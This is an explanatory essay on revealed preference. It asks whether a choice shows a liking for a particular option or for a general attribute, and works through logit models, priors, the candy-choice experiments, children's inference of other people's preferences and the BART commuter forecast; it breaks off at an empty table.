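# What a choice reveals: a preference for the option chosen or for a more general value

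## Two readings of the same choice

Revealed preference is the idea that an observer can learn what people want by watching what they choose. Economists developed it to study shoppers, and psychologists, roboticists and the people who train language models now rely on versions of it. But someone who picks one thing over another may like that particular thing, or may care about something more general that it offers, such as a low price or a polite tone. The choice alone doesn't show which is true, though the two explanations can predict different choices when the options change.

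An *option* is one of the things a person could have chosen on a given occasion, and the *menu* is the full set of those options. An *attribute* is a property that several options can share, such as price or travel time. On the *object-specific reading*, a choice shows only that the person likes this particular option. On the *general-value reading*, the choice shows that the person values an attribute the option has or a principle it serves, and will favour that attribute or principle in other choices.

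### Goods and their characteristics

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Economists then explained purchases by utility, roughly the satisfaction a person gets from a good. Samuelson objected that once they had stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, this explanation was circular, because they said people buy whatever has the most utility for them but inferred which good that was from what people bought. He proposed to start from the purchases themselves. Wong's *New theory* quotes his suggestion that the theory of the consumer "could be founded on three postulates".

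The postulate that later writers used most is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B. Her purchase reveals a preference for A over B. If her preferences don't change, she will never buy B on another day when she could afford A. An observer can check this against her receipts and the shelf prices without asking her anything.

Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, traces the theory from Samuelson to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem. Afriat showed that a finite record of prices and purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it contains no cycle, such as one where a shopper's purchases imply a ranking of A above B, B above C, and C strictly above A. The claim that a shopper maximises utility can therefore be tested, and an analyst whose data pass the test can construct a utility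 function from them.

That function still doesn't explain why someone chose A over B, because its inputs are only quantities of named goods. An analyst can use a function for tea and biscuits to rank any two baskets of tea and biscuits, but the function doesn't include the strength of the tea, or coffee if nobody sold it during the period on record.

The Australian economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) that people want the characteristics, or attributes, of goods rather than the goods themselves. A traveller buys a train ticket to get from one town to another, and would be as happy with anything else that got her there as fast and as cheaply.

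Lancaster assumed that each good yields several characteristics in fixed proportions, which makes a choice hard for an observer to interpret. A shopper who wants strong tea can't buy the strength alone; she also takes the price, the blend and the box. The observer sees her choose one packet and has to guess which of its properties she chose it for, if any.

### A constant and a weight

Economists who study choices between separate options, such as car or bus, have a standard way of writing both readings into one equation. With a single attribute it is

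$$U = \text{option constant} + \text{attribute weight} \times \text{attribute}$$

The *option constant* is the part of an option's estimated utility that is specific to that option. The *attribute weight* is the estimated utility of one unit of an attribute, and is the same for every option that has it. In a purely object-specific reading, all of the estimated utility comes from the constant, while in a purely general-value reading it all comes from the weight. Mixtures are possible. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of NYU Stern lecture slides, has a fuller version with terms for the chooser's characteristics and a random error.

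To get from utilities to choices, analysts most often use the *logit choice rule*: a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. For option $i$ on a menu of options $j$,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{U_i}}{\sum_j e^{U_j}}$$

The logit rule can be derived by assuming that people always take the option with the highest utility, but that part of each utility is hidden from the analyst. The derivation also assumes that these hidden parts are independent random draws from the extreme-value, or Gumbel, distribution. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a guide for travel forecasters, starts from that distribution.

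Psychologists such as Duncan Luce attributed the randomness to chance in the individual's own choice. The economist Daniel McFadden, whose version most applied work now follows, treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) when it awarded him a share of the economics prize. Looking back in ACCESS Magazine, McFadden described a population with varied tastes, in which each person switches when the changing cost of an option reaches their tipping point. Both views use the same formula, but if "nine in ten" describes a crowd, the average weight may not match the tastes of anyone in it.

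Only differences in utility matter under this rule. Adding the same amount to every option changes no probability, as the econometrician Heiss points out, so analysts give a constant to every option except one, which serves as the reference. With two options, A and B, the rule reduces to something very simple:

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = U_A - U_B$$

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing A. An analyst can calculate it from a tally of purchases.

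### Two teas and a packet of biscuits

A shop sells two teas, one £2 cheaper than the other. A shopper picks the cheaper tea nine times in ten. Her odds of picking it are nine to one, so her log-odds are $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

Take the dearer tea as the reference and let the attribute be the number of pounds saved. The cheaper tea then has a constant, $c$, and a saving of 2 multiplied by a weight per pound, $w$. The shopper's record requires that

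$$c + 2w = 2.2$$

and requires nothing else. A constant of 2.2 with a weight of zero fits perfectly: she likes that tea, and its price is a coincidence. A constant of zero with a weight of 1.1 per pound fits perfectly too: she likes saving money and would have bought any tea that was £2 cheaper. So does every other pair of numbers on the line between them.

In the shopper's record, this tea is always £2 cheaper, so a thousand more purchases of the same kind would let an observer estimate the 2.2 more precisely but would not show how it divides between the tea and the saving. This is a *confound*, which means that two possible reasons for a choice always occur together in the data.

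The two readings make different predictions when she chooses between two packets of biscuits, one £1 cheaper than the other. On the object-specific reading, the constant of 2.2 applies only to the tea. The biscuits have their own constants, which can't be inferred from her tea purchases, so this reading predicts a 50% chance that she picks the cheaper packet. On the general-value reading, the weight of 1.1 per pound applies to biscuits too. A £1 saving gives log-odds of 1.1, or about a 75% chance that she picks the cheaper packet.

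The two models give the same results for every purchase in the record, but their figures here differ widely, at fifty and seventy-five per cent. A shopkeeper deciding which biscuits to stock would order differently depending on which model he had fitted, and he could not tell from the till data if he had fitted the wrong one.

### Where the split comes from

An analyst who wants one prediction has to add an assumption from outside the data. This is usually a *prior*, which specifies in advance how large the constant and the weight are likely to be.

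Suppose the analyst expects both numbers to lie around zero and describes each with a normal distribution, the constant with variance $s_c^2$ and the weight with variance $s_w^2$. Write $x$ for the price gap in pounds and $L$ for the observed log-odds. The best-fitting pair maximises the log-likelihood $\ell$, which measures how well the pair accounts for the purchases, minus a penalty for straying from zero:

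$$\ell(c + xw) - \frac{c^2}{2s_c^2} - \frac{w^2}{2s_w^2}$$

At the maximum the derivatives with respect to $c$ and $w$ are both zero. That gives two conditions:

$$\ell' = \frac{c}{s_c^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x\,\ell' = \frac{w}{s_w^2}$$

Dividing one by the other removes $\ell'$, and the purchases go with it:

$$\frac{w}{c} = \frac{x\,s_w^2}{s_c^2}$$

The ratio of weight to constant depends on the price gap and the two prior variances. The number of purchases doesn't come into it, and neither does the share that went to the cheaper tea. Those affect only the total. When the purchases are few, the penalty pulls both numbers towards zero in step; when they are many, the total settles at $c + xw = L$, and the solution is

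$$c = \frac{L\,s_c^2}{s_c^2 + x^2 s_w^2} \qquad\qquad w = \frac{L\,x\,s_w^2}{s_c^2 + x^2 s_w^2}$$

For the teas, $x$ is 2 and $L$ is 2.2. If both variances are 1, the denominator is 5, the constant is 0.44 and the weight is 0.88 per pound. The biscuits then have log-odds of 0.88, so the model predicts that the shopper takes the cheaper packet about 71% of the time. Other priors give other answers from the same till receipts:

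| Prior standard deviation of the constant | Prior standard deviation of the weight per £ | Fitted constant | Fitted weight per £ | Cheaper tea | Cheaper biscuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (no weight allowed) | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.34 | 90% | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 90% | 71% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 90% | 74% |
| 0 (no constant allowed) | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 90% | 75% |

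The 71% in the middle row isn't neutral, even though the priors are equal, because it depends on the unit of price. The variance of 1 is for the weight *per pound*. If the analyst records prices in pence and again gives both numbers a variance of 1, the price gap becomes 200, nearly all of the 2.2 goes to the weight, and the biscuit prediction rises to 75%. If he records prices in tens of pounds, the gap becomes 0.2, nearly all of the 2.2 goes to the constant, and the prediction falls to 51%. In all three cases the shopper is the same and the two variances are equal. To justify one of these figures over the others, he would need evidence about how much people's liking for particular teas varies compared with how much their sensitivity to price varies, and he can't get that from one shopper's tea purchases.

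The result also depends on the shape of the prior. Some analysts penalise the absolute size of each number instead of its square. With prices in pounds and both numbers penalised at the same rate, that rule attributes the whole 2.2 to the weight, because a weight of 1.1 accounts for the purchases with a smaller penalty than a constant of 2.2.

An analyst could at least report the uncertainty. With the equal priors, even unlimited tea purchases leave the weight with a standard deviation of about 0.45 around its estimate of 0.88. The middle 95% runs from roughly 0 to 1.8 per pound, which implies a probability of 50% to 85% for the biscuits, before allowing for any liking she may have for a particular biscuit. More tea purchases at the same prices would never narrow that range, but purchases in a week when the two teas cost the same would.

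Analysts who never write down a prior make the same decision when they choose which terms to put in the model. Leaving out the constant is equivalent to the last row of the table. Tardiff (1978), in *The Use of Alternative Specific Constants in Choice Modeling*, showed how this can mislead, using a made-up town where one man in ten and one woman in ten ride the bus. He coded men as 0 and women as 1. A logit model with a constant gives a constant of −2.2 and correctly gives being a woman a weight of zero, since sex makes no difference in this town. A model without a constant gives a weight of −2.2, as if being a woman kept people off the bus. The same 2.2 (with its sign reversed, since most people here say no) moves from the constant to the weight because the weight is the only term left in the model.

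The variable in that town describes the traveller rather than the option, but the same arithmetic applies. The mistake is easier to detect there than in the tea shop, because the data on the men, who are coded 0, determine the constant. The tea shop provides no equivalent data, since the shopper never faces a price gap of zero.

A missing constant can be harder to detect in real data. Tardiff fitted models with and without the constant to data on 217 people surveyed in Santa Monica and West Los Angeles in 1973, to predict whether each person had used a bus in the past month. Without the constant, the estimated effect of having more cars per licensed driver went from −1.43 to −1.89, and the estimate for sex changed sign, though it was statistically insignificant in both models. The overall fit hardly changed, with a log-likelihood of −99.4 with the constant and −101.0 without, so an analyst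 who compared the models on fit alone could easily have kept the wrong one.

### What the object-specific reading assumes

If we read the tea purchases as a liking for that particular tea, the constant representing that liking predicts well as long as the same tea is on offer. It does not apply to biscuits, and it gives little help with a tea that nobody has sold before, which is a serious limitation for anyone forecasting demand for something new.

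It also requires deciding what counts as the same tea. A new box probably doesn't matter, but a new blend under the old name might matter a great deal, and the till would record it as the same product. The equation has no rule for such cases, so the analyst supplies one, usually without noticing, when he chooses the product codes. Tardiff notes that travel models group many makes of car as "automobile" and give them one constant.

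A large constant is weaker evidence for the object-specific reading than it looks, because it includes the effect of whatever the listed attributes leave out. If the cheaper tea is also stronger and the analyst didn't record strength, the choices of a shopper who cares about strength will produce a high constant for that tea, even though she would look for the same general attribute in other teas. Tardiff treated constants as a diagnostic tool. In his view, an ideal model would have none, since people shouldn't respond to arbitrary labels, and a strong constant is a sign that something is missing from the theory. He still recommended including a full set of constants when the sample is large, because leaving them out can distort every other estimate.

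Later econometric work accounted for the missing attributes. *Discrete choice models with multiple unobserved choice characteristics* describes Steven Berry's 1994 method, which uses market shares to infer a single number for whatever the analyst can't observe about each product. That number improves the estimates, but the analyst can't tell from it whether buyers want the product itself or some property of it that nobody measured.

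A constant of 2.2 could describe two different shoppers. One is attached to this particular tea and would turn down another with the same leaf at the same price. The other wants a property of the tea that the dataset doesn't record. Calling both "brand loyal" hides this difference, which would matter if a rival copied the recipe, because only the second shopper might switch.

### What the general-value reading assumes

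An analyst first needs the right list of attributes. Perhaps the cheaper tea also comes in a plainer box, sits at eye level and belongs to the supermarket's own brand. Each of these explains the purchases as well as price does, and each leads to a different prediction about which biscuits the shopper will buy. Attributes also often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose a car dealer's German cars are all fast and expensive and his American cars are all slow and cheap. Even with decades of perfect sales records, he couldn't tell whether his customers were paying for the speed or for the country of origin.

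With a good list of attributes, the approach needs few parameters. Teas sold in two brands, three sizes, three blends and four grades can make up 72 different products. A model that treats each product separately needs 71 constants, while one that adds up attribute weights needs 8, provided the attributes don't interact. A large pack, for example, must add the same utility whatever the brand.

There is evidence that grocery shoppers behave roughly this way. Fader and Hardie (1996), in *Modeling Consumer Choice Among SKUs*, assumed that people don't form a preference for each stock-keeping unit (a single product in a single size and version) but judge its underlying attributes. Their model did substantially better than a more traditional one that made less use of attribute information. Seetharaman, Feinberg and Chintagunta (2003), in *Product Line Management*, describe the pattern we would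 expect if this is right, in which households that want a certain benefit switch often among the products that offer it and less often to products that lack it. Both works concern choices within a product category, where the list of attributes is short and stays the same, so they lend less support to the step from tea to biscuits.

That step needs weights that hold across settings. Even the weight on price can vary, though price should be the easiest case. A pound saved on tea buys exactly what a pound saved on biscuits buys, whereas strength has no obvious counterpart in a biscuit. A worked exercise from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, uses a single travel dataset to compare a model in which a franc of travel cost has the same weight for every mode of transport with one in which each mode has its own weight. The test statistic is 494, where anything above 6 would count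 against the shared weight. Since the weight on cost differs between modes of transport, it would be rash to assume that a price weight estimated on tea applies unchanged to biscuits.

One reason a weight might shift is that people judge prices against what they are used to paying. *Reference dependence loss aversion and brand choice* fitted a logit model to supermarket scanner data and found that shoppers give more weight to a loss relative to a reference point than to a gain of the same size. The model also predicted later purchases better than a standard logit. Suppose the tea shopper is used to paying the lower price and avoids the more expensive tea because it counts as a £2 loss. If she is used to paying the higher price for biscuits, the cheaper packet is a £1 gain, and a weight learned from her tea choice will overstate how much that gain attracts her.

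Or she may choose tea and biscuits with different amounts of care. Utility has no natural unit, as Heiss notes, so analysts set its scale by assuming a fixed amount of randomness in the choices. A weight of 1.1 can therefore mean that she cares a lot about money or that she chooses tea unusually carefully. If she cares just as much about money when choosing biscuits but her choices are twice as random, her effective weight there is 0.55 and the prediction drops from 75% to 63%.

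Finally, the general-value reading requires that the chooser knew what the options were like. If the shopper never looked at the prices and took the cheaper tea because she mistakenly believed it was organic, her choice doesn't reveal a liking for low prices, whatever the weight fitted to price. Her mistake matters much less for the object-specific reading. She'll keep buying that tea as long as she believes it is organic, so the constant fitted for that tea will keep predicting her purchases correctly, even though her reason for buying it is false.

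## Inferring a liking from the options turned down

Someone watching a friend choose often has only one choice to go on, far less data than a shopkeeper has in sales records. But the observer can usually see which options the friend turned down, and these affect how much the choice reveals.

*Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) opens with the question of whether a friend who went to see a comedy today likes comedies in general. The three psychologists suggested that the answer probably depends on what else was playing and on the films he has chosen before. Their experiment used bags of candy because they could control exactly what each bag contained.

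### Forty-seven choices between bags of candy

Forty-three students at Carnegie Mellon University each received 47 cards. A card showed one or more bags of candy, with at most five kinds of candy in all, and marked the bag that somebody had taken. That bag always contained a target candy, x. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked x, and could rank cards as tied. The researchers excluded two students whose rankings were far from everyone else's and averaged the other 41 rankings.

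The researchers proposed that people do this by *inverse decision-making*: they have a rough model of how likings lead to choices, and they run it backwards from the choice to the liking. In the forward direction, a bag's utility is the sum of the utilities of its candies, and the logit choice rule turns those sums into probabilities. Bayes' theorem then reverses the direction:

$$p(u \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{p(\text{choice} \mid u)\; p(u)}{p(\text{choice})}$$

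Here $u$ is a list of utilities, one for each candy, and $p(u)$ is the observer's prior. Jern and colleagues gave every candy the same normal prior, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the observer expects nearly all candies to be pleasant. The denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over all the likings the person might have. It is high when almost anyone would have chosen the same bag.

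A simpler version can be worked by hand. Suppose every other candy is worth 1, and x is worth either 1 (the person likes it no more than the rest) or 5 (she likes it a lot). Someone takes a bag with only x in it and leaves a bag with four other candies. If x is worth 1, the two bags are worth 1 and 4, and the probability of her choice is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^4} \approx 0.047$$

If x is worth 5, the probability is $e^5/(e^5 + e^4)$, or about 0.73. Her choice is about 15 times as probable if she likes x a lot. An observer who initially thought the two values equally likely should now be 94% sure of the higher one.

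Suppose she takes a bag containing x and three other candies, and leaves a bag with one candy. The probability of this choice is 0.953 if x is worth 1 and 0.999 if it is worth 5, a ratio of about 1.05 to 1, so the observer's confidence that x is worth 5 rises from 50% to 51%. She got x in both cases, but here almost anyone would have taken the larger bag.

| Bag taken | Bags turned down | Probability if x is worth 1 | Probability if x is worth 5 | Ratio |
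|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | One bag of four other candies | 4.7% | 73% | 15.4 |
| x | Four bags, each with one other candy | 20% | 93% | 4.7 |
| x and three others | One bag with one other candy | 95.3% | 99.9% | 1.05 |
| x and one other | Another bag with x and one other | 50% | 50% | 1 |

In the last row, x adds the same amount to both bags, so the choice provides no evidence about x. The students' average ranking of these four cards matched the order in the table.

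### How well the model matched the students

Jern and colleagues used their model to rank the cards in two ways, by the expected utility of x once the choice was known (*absolute utility*) and by the probability that x was the person's favourite (*relative utility*). For candy, both rankings differed from the students' average ranking by 2.3 places per card.

Two rival models each used only part of Bayes' theorem. *Surprise* ranked a card higher the less probable the choice was overall, and missed by 7.0 places. It goes wrong when there are four bags and all of them contain x, because any particular choice then has only about a one in four chance but is no evidence of a liking for x. *Representativeness* ranked a card higher the more probable the choice would be if x were the favourite. It missed by 17.8 places, which is worse than a random order would do. If there is only one bag, everyone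 is certain to take it, whether or not they love x. Representativeness uses only the probability that someone who loves x would take it, so it ranks a forced choice as excellent evidence.

A third kind of rival scored each card on surface features, such as the number of candies in the chosen bag and the number of bags turned down, without modeling the chooser. For most students, it took at least four features to do as well as absolute utility. For 14 students, even a weighted sum of all ten features did worse.

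The inverse models made one clear mistake. Thirteen of the cards contain no information about x, either because there is only one bag or because x is in every bag. The models gave all thirteen the same rank. The students put the single-bag cards lower, perhaps because it was obvious that nobody had made a choice.

### Electric shocks

A second group of 42 students sorted the same 47 cards, but the items in each option were electric shocks to different parts of the body. The students judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person found shock x relatively tolerable.

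The same arithmetic gives a different order for shocks. Suppose every other shock is worth −1, and x is worth either −1 or −5. If someone takes x alone to avoid four other shocks, her choice is evidence of about 3.5 to 1 that x is worth −1, since most people would prefer one shock to four. If she instead accepts x and three other shocks when she could have had just one, the evidence is about 52 to 1, so the kind of choice that revealed almost nothing about candy is the more informative of the two here.

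The students' rankings did change, but the models matched them less well. Relative utility was off by 4.3 places and absolute utility by 6.7. The students also agreed less with one another. When the researchers grouped students with similar rankings, absolute utility best fitted a group of eight and relative utility a group of twelve. Surface features better fitted two groups, nine students in total, and ten students belonged to no group.

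Jern and Kemp found something similar in *Decision factors that support preference learning*. They asked 320 people online to compare pairs of choices about shocks, and only four of the eight comparisons gave a statistically significant result. So the evidence that people infer preferences from choices is much stronger for candy than for shocks. Jern and Kemp suggest that people may be less familiar with choices between bad things, or that shocks in particular are hard to think about and chores would be easier.

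### What the 2017 paper adds

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, reported the card experiments again with further analysis. When they replaced the logit choice rule with each of two alternatives, the rankings for candy hardly changed. The correlation with the students' ranking was 0.98 with the logit rule and 0.96 or 0.97 with the alternatives. For shocks, one alternative did much worse, at 0.71 against 0.90. They also tested the surface-feature model on cards it had not been fitted to. Its average correlation for candy was 0.77, against 0.98 for the inverse model, which had no fitted parameters.

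Their analysis of individual students was less favourable to the inverse model. In the shock condition, a single surface feature outperformed the model for 21 of the 39 students. The best feature varied from student to student, so the students don't seem to have shared one shortcut.

The paper also addressed a puzzle from older work on how people explain each other's behaviour. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson tested two principles. An observer should be more confident that someone wanted x if the chosen option had few other attractions, and more confident if the person gave up many attractions to get it. These principles sometimes conflict. For example, Rachel chooses a bag containing only x over two bags with one candy each, while Lee chooses a bag containing x and another candy over two bags with two candies each. The first principle makes Rachel's choice the stronger evidence of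 wanting x, while the second favours Lee's because Lee gave up more. Newtson's participants thought Rachel's choice was the stronger evidence, but he had no explanation for why the first principle should outweigh the second.

With the value of every other candy fixed at 1, as in the arithmetic above, Rachel's and Lee's choices are equally strong evidence that they like x, at 2.9 to 1. Lee's choice becomes weaker evidence than Rachel's when the observer is also unsure what the other candies are worth. He might have chosen his bag for its second candy, and even if he loves x, one of the bags he refused might have suited him better. The full model therefore treats Rachel's choice as the stronger evidence, as did the online participants whom Jern and colleagues recruited.

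In the last experiment, 30 participants treated someone's making the same choice several times as further evidence of what that person liked. This suggests that they expect other people's choices to be somewhat random, since a repeated choice would add no information if people always took the option they liked best.

### From candy to comedies

The candy model has attribute weights and no option constants. A bag is worth the sum of its candies, so nobody in the model can be attached to a particular bag. The researchers asked only about candy x, not whether someone who likes x would like other candies of the same sort. The students only had to rank evidence for a single attribute and didn't have to divide a liking between two sources, as one does in the tea shop. This helps to explain why Jern and colleagues found that the choice of prior made little difference.

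The question about comedies does require that division. Suppose five films are showing and the friend picks a comedy. Perhaps he likes that film in particular, which adds 4 to its utility. Perhaps he likes comedies, which adds 4 to every comedy on the menu. Or perhaps he has no special liking for either, and all five films are equal to him. The logit rule gives the probability of his choice in each case:

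| The other four films | He likes this film | He likes comedies | He likes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four horror films | 93% | 93% | 20% |
| Two comedies and two horror films | 93% | 33% | 20% |
| Four comedies | 93% | 20% | 20% |

If he chose this comedy over four others, a general liking for comedies makes his choice no more likely than indifference does, because it would have raised the utility of all five films equally. A liking for this film in particular makes the choice nearly five times as likely. Turning down the other comedies is therefore evidence that he likes this particular film.

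If every film he turned down was a horror film, his choice is good evidence against indifference but doesn't show whether he likes that particular film or its genre. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three explanations should now assign 45% to a liking for the film, 45% to a liking for the genre and 10% to indifference. Adding more horror films to the menu would make indifference less likely but leave the other two explanations tied. The tea shop example had the same confound. An observer who concludes that he likes comedies is relying on a prior belief that people's tastes in film depend on genre.

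His earlier choices can help if they were of different films. Suppose that last week this film wasn't showing, and he chose another comedy over four horror films. The probability of that choice is 93% if he likes comedies, but only 20% if he likes this week's film in particular.

The calculation also depends on the observer counting the options correctly. Jern and colleagues give the example of a commuter who chooses to drive rather than take the bus. If the bus company paints half its buses red and half blue, the model gives a stronger estimate of the commuter's liking for driving because it counts two rejected buses, even though the commuter has turned down nothing new. Counting four nearly identical horror films separately would exaggerate the friend's enthusiasm in the same way.

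A bundle's utility may also differ from the sum of its items' utilities. A Blu-ray disc is worth little without a player, so someone who takes a bundle containing both may want the pair. That possibility makes her choice weaker evidence that she wanted anything else in the bundle.

### Children and the contents of the box

Children take account of the available options long before they can do this arithmetic. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) tested this in *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, and *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) gives the results for three- and four-year-olds. The children watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box. Some saw a box containing only red discs, while for others red discs made up half of the toys, or just 18%. Each child then picked the toy they thought Squirrel liked from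 a red disc, a blue flower and an unfamiliar yellow cylinder. The experimenter repeated the procedure with other toys.

Children had two tries, and on average they picked the type Squirrel had taken 0.96 times when the box held only that type, 1.29 times when it made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it was scarce. Guessing would give 0.67. Squirrel did the same thing each time, so the difference came from what he left behind. Drawing at random would produce five red discs about once in 32 attempts from the half-and-half box, and about once in 5,300 from the box where they were scarce.

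Toddlers between 18 and 24 months old made a similar distinction, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. They watched an adult take five toys of one type from a box and play happily with them, and inferred a preference only if the box held few toys of that type.

Lucas and colleagues showed that the logit rule and Bayes' theorem together could account for the preschoolers' picks, except that the children who saw only red discs chose the disc a little more often than the model predicted. The model fitted better once the researchers added an unseen option, as if Squirrel could have taken something else or nothing. That assumption is reasonable, but those children's picks weren't significantly different from guessing, so the mismatch may not need explaining.

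### New objects

Much of the evidence on whether infants extend a preference to new objects comes from how long they look. Researchers show an infant the same event until she loses interest, then change something. If she looks longer at one change than at another, they infer that she didn't expect it.

Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, used this method with 13-month-olds in Shanghai. Thirty infants repeatedly watched an actor say that she or he liked one of two objects with different shapes. The researchers then changed the colours of both objects. Infants looked for about 28 seconds in total when the same actor preferred the other shape, compared with 15 seconds when the actor still preferred the original shape in its new colour. A second experiment with a simpler procedure found a smaller but still significant gap, with looking times of about 36 and 29 seconds.

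The infants who accepted a recoloured object when the alternative was a different shape may not have noticed the new colour. To check, Liu and Sun showed 24 infants the original object beside the recoloured one while the actor asked which one she or he liked. The infants looked at the original for 5.1 seconds and the recoloured one for 3.0, so they could tell the two apart and apparently took the original as the better answer. In the choice equation, this looks like a weight on shape plus something extra for the original, which could be a constant for that object or a weight on its colour.

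Infants can also infer that someone likes a particular colour. Liu and Sun describe a 2010 study by Luo and Beck in which 16-month-olds saw an actor choose a red toy pepper over a black cup, and then a red pyramid over a yellow house. The infants then expected the actor to choose a red screen over a green one. The two red objects had different shapes, so a liking for the pepper alone couldn't explain both choices.

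Older children seem to limit how far they extend a preference. Lucas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Fawcett and Markson in which two-year-olds learned that one adult shared their taste in toys and another didn't. The children were more likely to rely on the first adult's taste for a new, hidden toy than for a hidden food. They treated a shared liking for some toys as stronger evidence about other toys than about things in general.

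Children can face the same problem that economists have with incomplete lists of attributes. Lucas and colleagues warn that if someone chooses something for a feature that a child doesn't notice, the child may conclude that the person likes some other feature that happens to go with it.

### Other people

The 13-month-olds didn't seem to assume that a new actor shared the first one's taste. When Liu and Sun brought in a second actor who had never expressed a preference, the infants looked about equally long whichever object that actor chose.

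Yet slightly older infants sometimes behave as if everyone likes what they like. In a 1997 experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked for some. Lucas and colleagues report that one of eight 14-month-olds offered broccoli, compared with 18 of 26 at 18 months. Eight is a small group, and handing over food is a harder test than looking at a screen, so this doesn't flatly contradict the Shanghai result.

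Lucas and colleagues explain the change with age as a reasonable response to growing evidence. A child who has mostly seen her own family, whose tastes resemble hers, can explain nearly everything she has seen by assuming that all people like the same things. The theory that each person has their own likings is more complicated, so she needs to see enough disagreements to justify adopting it. In their simulations, a learner who starts with no bias towards either theory makes this shift as it gets more observations.

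How a child learns of a preference can also affect whether she extends it to other people. In *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, Egyed, Király and Gergely had an adult express emotions towards objects in front of 18-month-olds. When the adult first signalled that the display was meant for the infant, infants took it as information about the object and expected it to apply to other people too. When the adult didn't address them, they took it as that adult's own attitude. A girl who sees her father enjoying olives may learn that he likes them, but if he catches her eye and smiles at the bowl, she may learn that olives are good. The infants saw displays of emotion rather than choices, so it isn't clear that they would draw the same distinction when someone picks a toy out of a box.

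## Forecasting riders for a railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s, transport planners in the San Francisco Bay Area had to forecast how many commuters would take a train that nobody had ridden. Like infants predicting an actor's choice between new objects, they had to predict a choice they had never seen anyone make. Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART, was a 71-mile railway serving San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and their suburbs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation and Travel Impacts of BART* (1976) describes it as the first regional rapid transit system to open in the United States in 50 years. An interim service began in September 1972, and the final link opened two years later.

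The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that this figure came very loosely from a gravity model, with some boosterism added. A gravity model divides a city into zones and assumes that more people travel between zones that are larger and closer together. It does not represent individual travellers, and McFadden thought it gave planners little help with a new railway. In 1971 he proposed modelling the choices of individual commuters instead.

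### A constant that nobody could estimate

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977), by Kenneth Train, an economist on the Berkeley project, describes the model and how well it performed. The team fitted the model to data from 771 workers surveyed before BART was available to them. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one.

On a purely object-specific reading, these choices reveal a constant for each of the four options but nothing about a constant for BART. If BART had been running and all 771 workers had turned it down, an analyst could have inferred that its constant was low. But BART wasn't available, so a constant of −10 fits the survey exactly as well as a constant of +10, and the forecast could be anything from almost nobody to almost everybody. The analyst could use the bus's constant for BART, but the forecast would then give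 both the same share, however fast BART ran and wherever its stations were.

The general-value reading does better because BART shares attributes with the bus and the car. A BART trip takes time, costs money and usually requires a walk. If commuters' existing choices reveal how much weight they give each of these drawbacks, a forecaster can apply the same weights to the train.

### From the survey to the forecast

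The team first recorded how each worker travelled, together with the time and cost of every option that worker had. They then estimated the weights that best accounted for the choices, using the logit choice rule. These were the main weights on time:

| One more minute per round trip | Change in utility | Equivalent loss of after-tax pay |
|---|---|---|
| In a car | −0.064 | 2.3 minutes' pay |
| On a bus | −0.026 | 0.9 minutes' pay |
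| Walking to or from a bus | −0.069 | 2.4 minutes' pay |
| Waiting to change buses | −0.054 | 1.9 minutes' pay |
| Between one bus and the next | −0.032 | 1.1 minutes' pay |

The last column is each weight divided by the weight on cost. A commuter would give up about 2.4 minutes' pay to avoid a minute of walking. The model also included the number of cars and drivers in the household and the commuter's income, home location and work location.

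The next step was to describe BART by the same attributes. Suppose a commuter could walk to either a bus or a BART station. BART would save her 20 minutes of riding a day but add 10 minutes of walking, at the same fare and with the same wait. If a minute on a train is no better or worse than a minute on a bus, the difference in utility is

$$20 \times 0.0259 - 10 \times 0.0689 = -0.17$$

She would choose BART over the other option about 46% of the time. The team predicted the shares for the whole region by calculating each commuter's probability of choosing each option and averaging over everyone in the sample.

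Even this short calculation requires deciding which attributes count as the same. Commuters in the survey disliked a minute in a car more than a minute on a bus, and Train could reject the hypothesis that the two had equal weights. He suggested that the reason was driving in rush-hour traffic. The team had to decide which weight to give a minute on BART, and they treated it as a minute on public transport.

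### Borrowing from the bus

The calculation above also assumes that BART and the bus have the same constant. Train split BART into three options, by whether people reached the station on foot, by bus or by car. He gave BART reached on foot or by bus the constant of a bus reached on foot, which was zero because that bus was the reference option. He gave BART reached by car the constant of a bus reached by car, −5.49.

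He chose which constants to copy by resemblance, matching the options that involved a car with each other, although he could have treated all three BART options like the bus reached on foot. The constants included the effects of discomfort and the fear of crime, so copying them meant assuming that these affected BART passengers as much as bus passengers. Nobody could check this assumption from choices made before BART opened.

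### Two sets of results

The team interviewed commuters again in 1975, when BART was running. McFadden reports that the model predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips and that the actual share was 6.2%. He called the forecast "spot on", and it was much closer than the official forecast of 15%.

However, his figures are the same, apart from rounding, as a set that Train calculated after removing one of the BART options. The full model had done much worse:

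| | Predicted, full model | Actual, everyone | Predicted, without BART on foot | Actual, without BART on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
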